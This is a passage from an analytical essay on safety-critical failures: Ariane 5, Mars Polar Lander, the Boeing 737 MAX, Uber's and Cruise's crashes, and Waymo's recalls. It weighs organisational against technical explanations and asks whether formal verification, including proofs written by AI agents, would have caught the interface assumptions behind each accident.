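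The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examines how the FAA certified the aircraft's flight controls. The FAA requested the review after the second crash, and the reviewers came from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to approve much of the design on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate in this way, and the reviewers did not consider extensive delegation unsafe in itself, as long as the regulator stayed engaged.

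In this case the FAA did not stay involved enough. The reviewers found that it had "inadequate awareness of the MCAS function" and could not independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing also had to approve the parts of the design whose approval the FAA had not delegated to Boeing, but it had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with key aspects of the aircraft. The reviewers also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA.

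The information was lost in several places. Boeing did not consistently update its hazard assessments and other certification documents as MCAS's limit grew from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and no single document evaluated MCAS as a complete function. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* adds that Boeing's technical description did not fully explain when MCAS would act or how far it could push the nose down. A draft of the pilots' manual covered MCAS but the final version did not, so the FAA board that judged training needs was not fully aware of the function. The phrase "inadequate awareness" does not rule out that individual FAA staff knew about the larger limit. The chairman, Christopher Hart, raised the question of poor communication but did not reach a conclusion about it.

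The rules also required Boeing to reassess only the parts of the MAX that had changed and the areas those changes affected, because the FAA treated the plane as a change to an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, but that the process did not adequately cover cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or human factors.

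Better oversight of Boeing might not have caught the assumption about how pilots would respond. The assumption came from the FAA's own guidance, so an examiner who compared it with that guidance would have found that they matched.

However, Boeing had contrary evidence. According to ASIS International, a report by the US House transportation committee found that Boeing had concealed test data from the FAA in which a test pilot had judged an MCAS event "catastrophic". If so, clearer documents would not have helped much, because Boeing kept the fact from the people who needed it. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but the international reviewers, who had no such tie, also found that the FAA was poorly informed.

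### Uber: one company, one person

Uber's case fits the hypothesis least well. Uber wrote the driving software, trained the operators and set the procedures, so no contract separated the people with the knowledge from the people making the decisions. The company already knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks.

Uber knew much less about its operators. Before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, and the NTSB found that it rarely checked on the remaining operator. A colleague in the next seat would almost certainly have noticed a television show playing on the operator's phone.

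Occasional checks could have replaced some of that supervision. Suppose managers had reviewed a random 5% of trips, and the operator had been distracted on half of the 73 trips she had made on this route. That half is a guess for illustration. The chance of catching her at least once would have been

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)⁷³ ≈ 84%

This knowledge would have been cheap to get, but nobody had the job of getting it.

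### Two readings of the same accidents

On the first reading, each accident was caused by a false technical assumption that better engineering can remove. Le Lann defends this view most firmly. He lists eight computing projects that failed, ran late or were cancelled, including Ariane 5, a stock exchange system and an air traffic control system. He blames the lack of proof-based methods like his own, rather than poor management or poor programming. Such a method would have required someone to ask a flight engineer for the range of the rocket's horizontal velocity, which would have brought the two halves of the knowledge together however the contracts were arranged. But his paper works through only Ariane 5 in detail, so its claim about the other seven is an assertion.

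A better argument for this reading is that organisational problems are too common to explain rare accidents. Delegated certification is normal around the world. In his covering letter, Hart says the FAA's process played a large part in a safety record of one airline passenger death in the United States in more than ten years. Other manufacturers also face deadlines and competitors. The MAX differed in having a particular function, MCAS, that relied on one sensor. The FAA's own conclusions accordingly begin with three technical issues in the design of MCAS.

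On the second reading, every large project makes many false assumptions, and its organisation and incentives determine how many go uncorrected. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the committee's five main factors, and only one, faulty assumptions about design and performance, is technical. The others are production pressure, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing staff working for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over its regulator. Boeing cut costs and protected its schedule to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. According to Levin's *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020), the committee denied that the crashes resulted from any single "technical mistake".

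Mars Polar Lander is the strongest evidence for this reading. It shared a project and a budget with Mars Climate Orbiter, and NASA lost the two ten weeks apart because of unrelated assumptions. Correcting the orbiter's units did not fix the lander's touchdown software. The engineers also already knew the right method, since they had run the leg test with the flight software. Their only mistake was not repeating it.

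The weakness of the organisational explanation is that it is hard to prove wrong. An investigator who looks for pressure, tired staff and poor communication will find them in most projects, including successful ones.

### What would tell the two readings apart?

If organisation matters most, projects under less pressure should lose fewer spacecraft even when the engineering is equally hard. NASA's assessment team compared six missions from the same laboratory and period, when NASA was trying to build spacecraft "faster, better, cheaper":

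| Mission | Outcome | Project manager | Margins in money, time and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | Success | Experienced | Adequate |
| Mars Pathfinder | Success | Experienced | Adequate |
| Deep Space 1 | Success | Inexperienced, with help from senior managers | Inadequate, until the project cut its goals and delayed the launch |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Lost | Inexperienced | Inadequate |
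| Mars Polar Lander | Lost | Inexperienced | Inadequate |
| Deep Space 2 | Lost | Inexperienced | Inadequate |

The pattern is perfect, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If a feature belongs to three of six missions at random, the chance that they are exactly the three successes is

1 / C(6,3) = 1/20

Since the orbiter and the lander were a single project, counting five projects is fairer, which makes the chance 1 in 10. The assessment team also knew the outcomes before it chose which features to compare. A team that considers ten features this way should expect about one to match by luck.

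Deep Space 1 is the most informative of the six projects because it started with too little margin and succeeded after the pressure was reduced. This favours the organisational reading. Pathfinder shows that a project can succeed on a low budget. But evidence for the technical reading would be a project that stayed under heavy pressure, used better methods and lost nothing, and none of the six fits that description.

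Another test is to search the rest of the machine for faults after the accident. An organisation that lets one assumption through has probably let through others, so finding more faults suggests an organisational failure rather than an isolated technical slip. On Mars Polar Lander, JPL's investigators found several design weaknesses that could each have destroyed the mission. Their list of software problems to correct before the next landing included a radar that might mistake the falling heat shield for the ground. On the MAX, the FAA found a second fault that was safe only if pilots reacted quickly. ESA reviewed all of Ariane 5's software and found no fundamental problem. This test therefore favours the organisational explanation for the lander and the MAX, and the technical one for Ariane 5. But engineers seldom search a successful machine this thoroughly, so nobody knows how many faults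 a healthy project would have.

Records of how projects closed reviewers' concerns are a third kind of evidence, and they might settle more. The Mars Polar Lander project kept such a record for every concern. With records from many projects, including successful ones, researchers could compare how often concerns caused trouble in flight after an independent expert had checked them and after they were closed on the contractor's word. If the two rates were similar, money would be better spent on improving interface documents and tests than on extra checking.

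Some remedies can be adopted before this question is answered. JPL's investigators recommended that the engineer responsible for a sensor attend reviews of the software that reads it, that outsiders chair the main design reviews, and that anyone who raises a concern see the project's response. All three are organisational changes, but the first directly addresses the interface between sensor and software, where the fault that probably destroyed the lander arose. Attending that review would have taken one engineer an afternoon.

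## Would formal verification have prevented these accidents?

Reviews depend on who attends and what they think to ask. Formal verification avoids this weakness because a computer checks the proof, which covers every case the mathematics describes. The investigators mention no such proof for any component that failed, so nobody can be sure whether one would have helped. But a proof prevents an accident only under certain conditions, and the accident reports show which of them each project met.

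Let S stand for what a proof assumes about the surroundings, N for its description of the neighbouring components, C for the component's own program, and P for the property that somebody wants to guarantee. The computer checks that

S ∧ N ∧ C ⇒ P

In the language of contracts, S and N make up the component's assumption and P is its guarantee. The proof establishes only the arrow. It helps in practice if four more things are true:

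- P is the right property, meaning that breaking it would cause the loss.
- S is true wherever people use the component.
- N matches what the neighbours do, including what they do when they fail.
- After any change to the program, its neighbours or its use, somebody repeats the proof or confirms that it still applies.

| Accident | Right property? | True surroundings? | Faithful neighbours? | Fresh proof? | Would a proof have helped? |
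|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Yes: "no number overflows" is a standard property | No: the partners left the trajectory out of the specification | Not needed to find the overflow | Needed when the unit moved to a new rocket | Probably, if it had made someone look up the new rocket's speed |
| Mars Polar Lander | Missing from the software specification | Yes | No: the programmers did not know about the legs' false signals | No relevant change | Probably, if someone had written "no shutdown before contact" |
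| 737 MAX | No: the hazard rating did not call for it | Yes | No: crews faced other alarms and did not respond as Boeing assumed | Needed when MCAS's limit rose to 2.5 degrees | Probably not |
| Uber | No obvious candidate for the whole car | No: people cross away from crosswalks | No: the operator was not watching | Needed when Uber removed the second operator | Probably not |

The last column is the least certain, since it involves guessing what engineers would have done when a proof failed.

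### Ariane 5: a proof that depends on a speed

Overflow is an easy error to check for because nobody has to think of it in advance. Cousot (2007) describes Astrée, a tool that can prove a program never ends in a run-time error, such as arithmetic overflow, without its users having to write a specification. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, by Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, reports such proofs for large aerospace programs. Astrée could not have checked the flight code in Ariane's inertial unit, because it analyses C and the unit ran Ada, but a similar tool for Ada would have faced the same task.

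Such a proof covers every "admissible" environment (Cousot's term), and someone has to decide which environments are admissible. For Ariane, the tool would have to prove that the horizontal bias (BH) fits in 16 bits for as long as alignment runs.

BH is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, v. Suppose, to keep the example simple, that the two are proportional, and let V be the velocity at which the converted number reaches 32,767. The tool then has to prove that

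v(t) ≤ V for every moment t while alignment runs

A verification tool can't rule out an overflow from the program alone, because v comes from the sensors. If engineers specify nothing about v, the tool reports a possible overflow.

Ariane 5 reached V about 29.2 seconds after lift-off, and alignment would have ended at 39.5 seconds. According to Lions, Ariane 4 built up horizontal velocity at a fifth of the rate, so at 29.2 seconds it would have been at about V/5. If velocity grows with the square of time, Ariane 4 finished alignment at

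V/5 × (39.5/29.2)² ≈ 0.37 V

and Ariane 5 would have reached about 1.8 V. If velocity grows with the cube of time, Ariane 4 still stays just under half of V. An engineer with Ariane 4's trajectory could therefore have completed the proof with room to spare, and an engineer with Ariane 5's could not have completed it at all.

A proof about the program can show that nothing overflows if v stays below V, and that result holds for both rockets. Whether v does stay below V depends on the rocket's trajectory, which still has to be checked separately.

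Formal verification might still have helped a lot. The engineers had already found the risky conversions by hand, which is most of what a proof tool would do. Their mistake was to then accept "a large margin of safety" as the reason for leaving BH unprotected. A proof tool would have required a numerical limit instead, which a trajectory engineer could have compared with the expected values.

The engineers could also have used Ariane 4's maximum as the premise, since the supplier had no other. The proof would then have succeeded, but the rocket would still have been lost. To prevent this, somebody has to check the premise again for each new rocket. Le Lann proposes that a project may reuse a proven design without further proof if the problem it originally solved was at least as demanding as the new one. Ariane 4's problem was less demanding than Ariane 5's, so by this rule the inertial unit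 needed a new proof. The Board similarly recommended that engineers give the documents justifying a decision as much attention as the code.

Le Lann also claims that the flight would have failed in the same way even if engineers had proved every module correct against its specification. He is right about the specification as written, because it did not forbid exceptions and required the processor to stop after one, as it did. A proof that no exception could occur would have had to go beyond the specification.

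### The argument over one line of code

Jézéquel and Meyer thought that a precondition, a condition that must hold before a routine runs, would probably have prevented the loss. In Eiffel, the language Meyer designed, programmers write such conditions into the code, and the one they proposed was in effect "the horizontal bias does not exceed its maximum". They saw three ways for it to work:

- Testers could switch on automatic checking of the condition.
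- The checks could stay on in flight, although they thought the limits on processor time would have ruled this out.
- Most importantly, a quality assurance team would have compared every call with its precondition and seen that Ariane 5 broke this one.

Checking a precondition during testing would have caught the fault only if someone had run a test with Ariane 5's trajectory, which nobody did. Garlington adds that such a test would have exposed the fault without any precondition. Checking the precondition in flight would have led to the same accident, because a broken precondition raises an exception, which would have stopped the processor.

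Garlington's most concrete objection is that the published condition is wrong. It applies to a routine that converts one integer into another, but the overflow happened earlier, in the conversion from floating point to integer. It also sets no lower limit, although a large negative number would have overflowed too. And if programmers had worked out the maximum from an incorrect scale factor, the check would have let bad values through.

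The condition was only an illustration in a two-page article, and anyone could correct it in a minute. But the two specialists who wrote it knew exactly which number had overflowed, so programmers who thought the overflow impossible could easily have got the condition wrong too.

Garlington also doubts that the reviewers could have used a correct condition. Quality assurance staff are often independent of the developers, which makes them better at noticing skipped procedures than at judging difficult technical questions. The company responsible for the whole rocket had the trajectory, but it had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, so its reviewers might not have questioned the omission.

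Jézéquel later replied on a web page that contracts in code are neither sufficient nor necessary, but that checking a component's specification before reusing it in a new context is necessary. Robert Dewar, a strong advocate of Ada, wrote on the same page that nobody could object to writing down complete interface requirements, but that the claim about Eiffel is unjustified because no language can force people to do things right. The two sides are close, and they mainly disagree about whether the code is the best place to state the limit.

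In a note for the University of Bielefeld (1998), Ladkin argues that Jézéquel and Meyer's reasoning is muddled, because they rule out errors of design, implementation and testing, leaving only errors in the requirements, and then recommend a change to the design. He still thinks their advice is good, but for a different reason. If a language made programmers write "no handler" next to every unprotected conversion, safety inspectors would see each decision to leave one unprotected, although he admits they might skim over it.

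Le Lann separates variables that only one program uses from those that depend on something outside it. This gives a practical rule for where to look. Engineers can list the variables that depend on a sensor and ask who supplied each range. Le Lann also thinks the Board blamed programmers for a question of physics, but this goes too far, because the Board also wanted trajectory data in specifications.

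### Mars Polar Lander: five steps to a shutdown

The lander's touchdown software is small enough to model as a state machine, which is a list of variables and the steps that change them. The flight code stored a touchdown signal after two positive readings in a row and never cleared it, whereas the corrected code for the 2001 lander cleared it at every reading. The model of one leg has two steps. `read(r)` takes a new sensor reading r, and `enable` checks the sensor once at 40 metres and then allows a shutdown.

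The property is that the engines are on until a leg touches the ground. This run of the flight code breaks it:

read(TRUE), read(TRUE), read(FALSE), enable, read(FALSE)

The first two readings are the false signal from the opening leg, and the engines stop at the third. The third reading is needed because without it, the sensor would still be on when checked.

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach and, if one of them breaks the property, returns the steps that lead to it. JPL lists six two-valued variables in the touchdown logic, four of which exist separately for each leg. With three legs that makes at most

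2² × 2¹² = 16,384 states

which a computer can search in seconds. The harder part is describing the sensors, because the result depends on what the model allows them to do:

| What the model allows a sensor to do | Flight code | Code with the line added for 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on only at touchdown, or jam on well before the 40-metre check | Safe | Safe |
| Also give brief false signals while the legs open | Unsafe | Safe |
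| Give false signals at any time | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The programmers assumed something like the first row, and a proof based on that assumption would have succeeded. Using the third row would expose the fault without any knowledge of the sensors, but it would also reject the corrected code, since two false readings in a row after the check would stop the engines. An engineer who got that result would have to ask the people who tested the legs when the sensors can give false signals. JPL recommended that projects identify all the hardware inputs to decisions such as engine shutdown and document how they behave, which would supply the value of N needed for a proof.

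The same five steps satisfy the software requirements as written:

| Requirement | What happens in the run |
|---|---|
| Check each sensor 100 times a second | A reading arrives every 10 milliseconds |
| Be able to check for touchdown whether or not shutdown is enabled | The software reads the sensors before the enable step |
| On enabling, mark a sensor bad if it shows touchdown twice in a row | The latest two readings are TRUE and FALSE, so the sensor stays good |
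| Declare a landing after two consecutive touchdown readings from a good sensor | The first two readings are TRUE, and the sensor is good |

The last requirement is the loose one. In symbols, it allows a shutdown at reading t if, for some reading s,

readings s − 1 and s are both TRUE, with s ≤ t

The designers needed s = t. English left this open, but nobody can write the formula without choosing one or the other.

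The sentence that engineers left out of the software specification, which banned any "use" of the data until the lander was close to the ground, would also have had to become precise. The flight code obeys it if "use" means only stopping the engines. A second, stricter meaning is that earlier readings must make no difference later on. To test this meaning, compare two runs:

- TRUE, TRUE, FALSE, FALSE, enable, FALSE
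- FALSE, FALSE, FALSE, FALSE, enable, FALSE

They are identical from the third reading on, but the engines stop only in the first. Under the second meaning, a model checker would have found the fault even if nobody on the project had known about the false signals.

Blackburn, Busser and colleagues applied a related method to the lander's software in *Mars Polar Lander fault identification using model-based testing* (2001). In model-based testing, engineers describe the required behaviour in a model and derive tests from it. They did this work after the loss, when the suspected fault was already public, so it is better evidence that the method can express the fault than that the method would have found it in 1998. Tests derived from the software specification alone would probably have passed, because the specification omitted the relevant requirement.

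The lander's other software error, in the switch to its backup radio receiver, involved two mistakes, one of which came from the interaction of two values in the spacecraft's database. A proof that covered only the program text and assumed those values were correct would have missed that mistake. The tests had set up the radio failure with commands sent after a successful landing, so they never used the values that would have been in place at touchdown. JPL recommended retesting the logic whenever someone changes a value that affects a decision, and recording how engineers arrived at every value.

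### What would anyone have written down for MCAS?

The obvious property to verify is that MCAS acts only under its stated conditions and never moves the stabilizer by more than its limit in a single activation. Boeing could have proved this, but the software behaved this way on both flights, so the crashes would still have happened.

A more useful property to prove is that the crew can keep control whatever one sensor reports. Proving it requires a model of how the crew responds. Boeing assumed that pilots would fully undo each activation, so in its model the stabilizer always returns to where it started, however often MCAS acts and whether the limit is 0.6 or 2.5 degrees. Repeating the proof after the limit rose would have changed very little, because if pilots respond within three seconds, the largest movement at any moment increases only from 0.6 to 0.81 degrees. The new proof would have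 been useless because it relied on the same wrong assumption about pilots.

If the model had let pilots use the trim switches in any way, a model checker would have found a sequence much like the last minute of Lion Air 610, in which short presses reset MCAS without undoing its trim. Boeing would then have had to change either the design or the model's assumptions about the crew. The redesigned MCAS acts only once for each high-angle-of-attack event, so it moves the stabilizer no further than one activation allows, however the crew uses the switches. This limit is easier to prove because the proof needs no assumption about how pilots trim.

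Boeing could also have specified that no single sensor failure may trigger MCAS. The design would have violated this requirement, because one false reading could trigger MCAS. But the Major rating allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor, so nobody would have tried to prove that it met the requirement.

### What would anyone have written down for Uber's car?

No one can prove that a self-driving car will never hit anyone, because a person can step out too late for any brakes. A weaker requirement is that the car stops for anyone who stands in its path for long enough. Uber's design did not meet this requirement, because the software declared an emergency only when the car could no longer stop within its braking limits, and then waited another second.

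Trying to prove the property would have quickly revealed this problem, but it would not have surprised Uber, which relied on the operator to brake. The proof succeeds if the model assumes that the operator always brakes in time, just as it does for Boeing if the pilots are assumed to respond in time.

Smaller properties are easier to state precisely, but someone has to think of them before the accident. The software in the car that hit Elaine Herzberg violated one such property, "Changing an object's label never deletes its earlier positions." A programmer who worried enough about changing labels to write that sentence would simply have kept the positions. Even with this property in place, a proof could begin only from the labels, because nobody has a formula that defines what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

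### Where verified software still fails

Because these four accidents involved no proofs, the best evidence about what proofs miss comes from software that has them. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three such systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers in agreement, which is notoriously hard to program correctly. They found 16 bugs:

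| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code joining the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request; a partial request crashed it |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not guarantee that a duplicated request would run only once |
| Proof tools | 3 | Under certain conditions, the tool accepted incorrect programs |

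Proof worked well where people had applied it. They had proved the correctness of the protocols, which are the rules the computers follow to reach agreement, and none of the bugs was in a protocol. Fonseca and colleagues had looked specifically for protocol bugs, and they found many among the known bugs in unverified systems.

The 11 bugs in the joining code all came from wrong assumptions about an adjacent component. Chapar's designers used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but ran it over a network service that can lose or duplicate messages. As on Ariane 5, the design was sound for the conditions it was originally made for. In Chapar, a duplicated message could bring back an old value, so that a user saw the reply to a request while the request itself seemed never to have happened.

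The three bugs in proof tools fall under a fifth condition, that the implication itself is trustworthy. On this evidence, it is the easiest condition to take for granted.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues may have missed bugs in the operating system or compiler because they concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications. They also built tests for the boundaries between verified and unverified code, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The three systems had no whole-system proofs, so they don't refute Le Lann's claim that such a proof would in theory make integration testing unnecessary. But their bugs lay at the edge of what people had proved, and a more extensive proof would still rely on assumptions about what lay outside it, such as the trajectory for Ariane 5 and the pilots for MCAS.

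Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* makes a similar point about Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Raft has a formal specification, yet its implementations still contain bugs. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also considers a formal specification a great starting point and thinks programmers would produce far more bugs without one.

AI agents now write many of the proofs, and similar gaps appear. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that build proved checkers for the results of automatic solvers. Independent reviewers found defects in the specifications, in the trusted code that the proofs relied on, and in the published standards. One false proof got through where two trusted components read the same text. No human had read the trusted code that interprets the input. The paper recommends testing any such pair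 against each other.

Recent verification projects state their assumptions better than Ariane's partners did. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists its assumptions, including that programs calling the verified code meet its preconditions, which is the assumption Ariane 5 broke. *Pre-QED* (2026) reuses existing test programs instead of writing a separate specification, and proves that each one runs without failing on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Each proof covers only the calls that its test program makes. Engineers who need a larger limit have to regenerate the specification and repeat the proof, so if somebody checks the size of the inputs, a change of use can't go unnoticed as it did between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5.

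A formal specification can also help without a proof of the running code. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) proved properties of a specification, then compared the production system with it on random inputs. Within the first 188 inputs, the comparison exposed a defect at the boundary between two subsystems that both the unit tests and the integration tests had missed. Later runs used at least 10,000 inputs for each of seven properties and found no disagreement. By a standard statistical rule, the true failure rate for each property is therefore probably below about 3 in 10,000 for inputs like those generated. This is the project's own account of its own bug.

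*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities in the verified code. It does report missing safety annotations, incorrect safety comments and documentation that misdescribed what functions do. In Rust, the annotation "unsafe" on a function warns programmers that they must guarantee something the compiler can't check. If the annotation is missing, the function still relies on its callers for that guarantee, but they get no warning. The verifiers noticed these omissions because they had to write down what each function needs.

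## Do newer self-driving systems fail at the same interfaces?

Uber's test car had a person behind the wheel, but later robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so the software has to handle its own mistakes or stop and wait for remote staff. Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, have both run such cars in American cities. When either company finds a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, even if the fix is only a software update. The companies write these reports themselves and keep them short, but they often explain which part of the software relied on which other part.

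### Cruise: a frontal impact treated as a side impact

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then drove on and dragged her about six metres. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the timeline from reports that Cruise had commissioned, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent:

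| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that she will cross the car's lane; the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The software stops tracking her steadily |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering because something occupies the road ahead |
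| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph; the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise explains that one subsystem both detected collisions and chose whether the car should stay put or pull over out of traffic, depending on what it had hit, where and how hard. To diagnose the impact, the subsystem needed accurate tracking of nearby objects up to the moment of contact. But the software had tracked the woman only intermittently for two seconds, and by then she was so close that the car's body blocked much of the view of its lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The subsystem classified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over.

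According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, a second input, the car's location, was wrong, and the car did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Exponent found no hardware or software failure.

Accounts differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Fox Business reported Exponent's view that the car could not have predicted the accident, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that it had accurately tracked both the woman and the Nissan. But Exponent also calculated that the car would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. This is plausible, because at 18.4 mph, or 8.2 metres per second, a car braking at 9 metres per second squared stops in about 3.8 metres, which leaves a third of a second to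 react. Cruise wrote in its recall report that the car "braked aggressively", but I put more trust in the recorded speeds, which show that it had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

Remote staff were the remaining safeguard. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, so it was already pulling over when they first saw it. It stopped again before finishing the manoeuvre only because the woman's body made a wheel slip. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

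Cruise recalled the software on 950 units and changed it so that the car would have stayed where it was. The change addressed the last failure in the sequence, but Cruise did not report a change to the tracking, which had failed first.

Cruise's communication with regulators also failed. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, included in a regulatory filing (Cruise, 2024), found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise's leaders planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly, and nobody described the dragging aloud. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

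### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls cover more kinds of mistake. The vehicle counts below are the cars that had the software, not the cars that went wrong:

| Filed | Vehicles | What happened | What relied on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup truck | The car's motion relied on a prediction of the pickup's path |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole | The planner relied on a damage score from perception, or else on a road edge in the map |
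| May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers | Either detection or the response to it was wrong |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove on while school buses were still stopped | A feature for not blocking buses relied on predictions of what others would do |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car drove on at reduced speed on a flooded road | Perception detected the water, but the response was too weak |
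| July 2026 | 3,871 | 13 cases of cars entering freeway construction zones | The planner relied on recognising the zone and on its ranking of hazards |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes | Not clear from press accounts |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | A car moved off after losing sight of a police officer | The planner apparently relied on seeing the officer at that moment |

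The towed pickup travelled backwards and at an angle, partly in the next lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), it persistently failed to follow behind the tow truck, and Waymo's software predicted its motion incorrectly. Waymo (2024) attributes the error to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. A second Waymo car hit the same pickup a few minutes after the first. Both cars ran the same software, so the second was vulnerable to the same error, as Ariane 5's backup inertial unit had been.

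NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that combined to cause the pole collision: the map had no hard road edge in front of the pole, perception gave the pole a low damage score, the pole was in the car's intended path, and nothing nearby made the car steer away. Waymo's specification called for the road edge, so the map did not meet it. Either a correct map or a correct damage score would have prevented the collision.

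For the collisions with chains and gates, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) gives the cause as "the manner in which the object was detected" or how the system responded. Waymo's engineers may know, but the public record doesn't show, which stage was at fault.

The flood case is unusual because the car's perception worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detected potentially impassable water on a 40 mph road and slowed without stopping. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where fast roads were likely to flood. In contract terms, Waymo strengthened the assumption because it couldn't yet strengthen the guarantee. This is sensible temporarily, but it makes safety depend on weather forecasts and maps.

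### An update that changed a neighbour

The school-bus recall is the clearest interface failure of the group. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on too soon.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why Waymo cars that had stopped near buses sometimes drove on. Waymo's software already had a feature that kept cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses, and it had not caused this behaviour before. Then a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that a stopped car was in the bus's way, and the existing feature moved the car on.

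Waymo found the first case through its monitoring on 22 September and installed a fix on all the cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows that the regulator had opened its own investigation after a media report of one incident.

The correction apparently did not solve the problem, so either Waymo did not fully correct the conflict it found or that conflict was not the only cause. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the violations under review happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that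 it had received no citations since March 2026. The NTSB is also investigating the Austin incidents.

The freeway recalls followed a similar course. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports six cases in Phoenix of cars driving past ramp closure signs, and seven cars near San Francisco that drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software in June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide.

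There were thirteen cases before the update and eleven after it, but the filings and press reports give no freeway mileage for either period, so these counts don't show whether the update helped. The eleven later cases do show that Waymo's checks before resuming missed some remaining problems.

The other recall of November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The fullest account is AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a weak source. It reports that on 8 May 2026 a Waymo car stopped at an officer's signal, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* confirms that the car first obeyed the signal, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic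 control* confirms that something temporarily obstructed the officer.

Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's history when her label changed, and Cruise's lost track of a woman whom a car had just hit. In all three cases the software needed something it had detected earlier but acted on what it could detect at that moment. Keeping information longer can also cause accidents. Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software kept a touchdown signal for a minute too long. A rule could keep the officer's stop signal in force until somebody gives a new one, but then the car could wait forever for an officer who has gone home. The contract has to specify what ends the signal as well as what starts it.

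These cases come from a biased list, since companies don't file reports about ordinary trips. Rivers cites Waymo's own claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which could be true despite every recall above. Some cases can't be classified yet. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into a crash that injured a child, and investigators have not published a cause.

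### Why it is hard to write a contract for learned perception

The tank's sensor was guaranteed to read within 5 centimetres of the true level. The usual claim for a learned classifier, such as "99% of frames labelled correctly", is weaker for three reasons.

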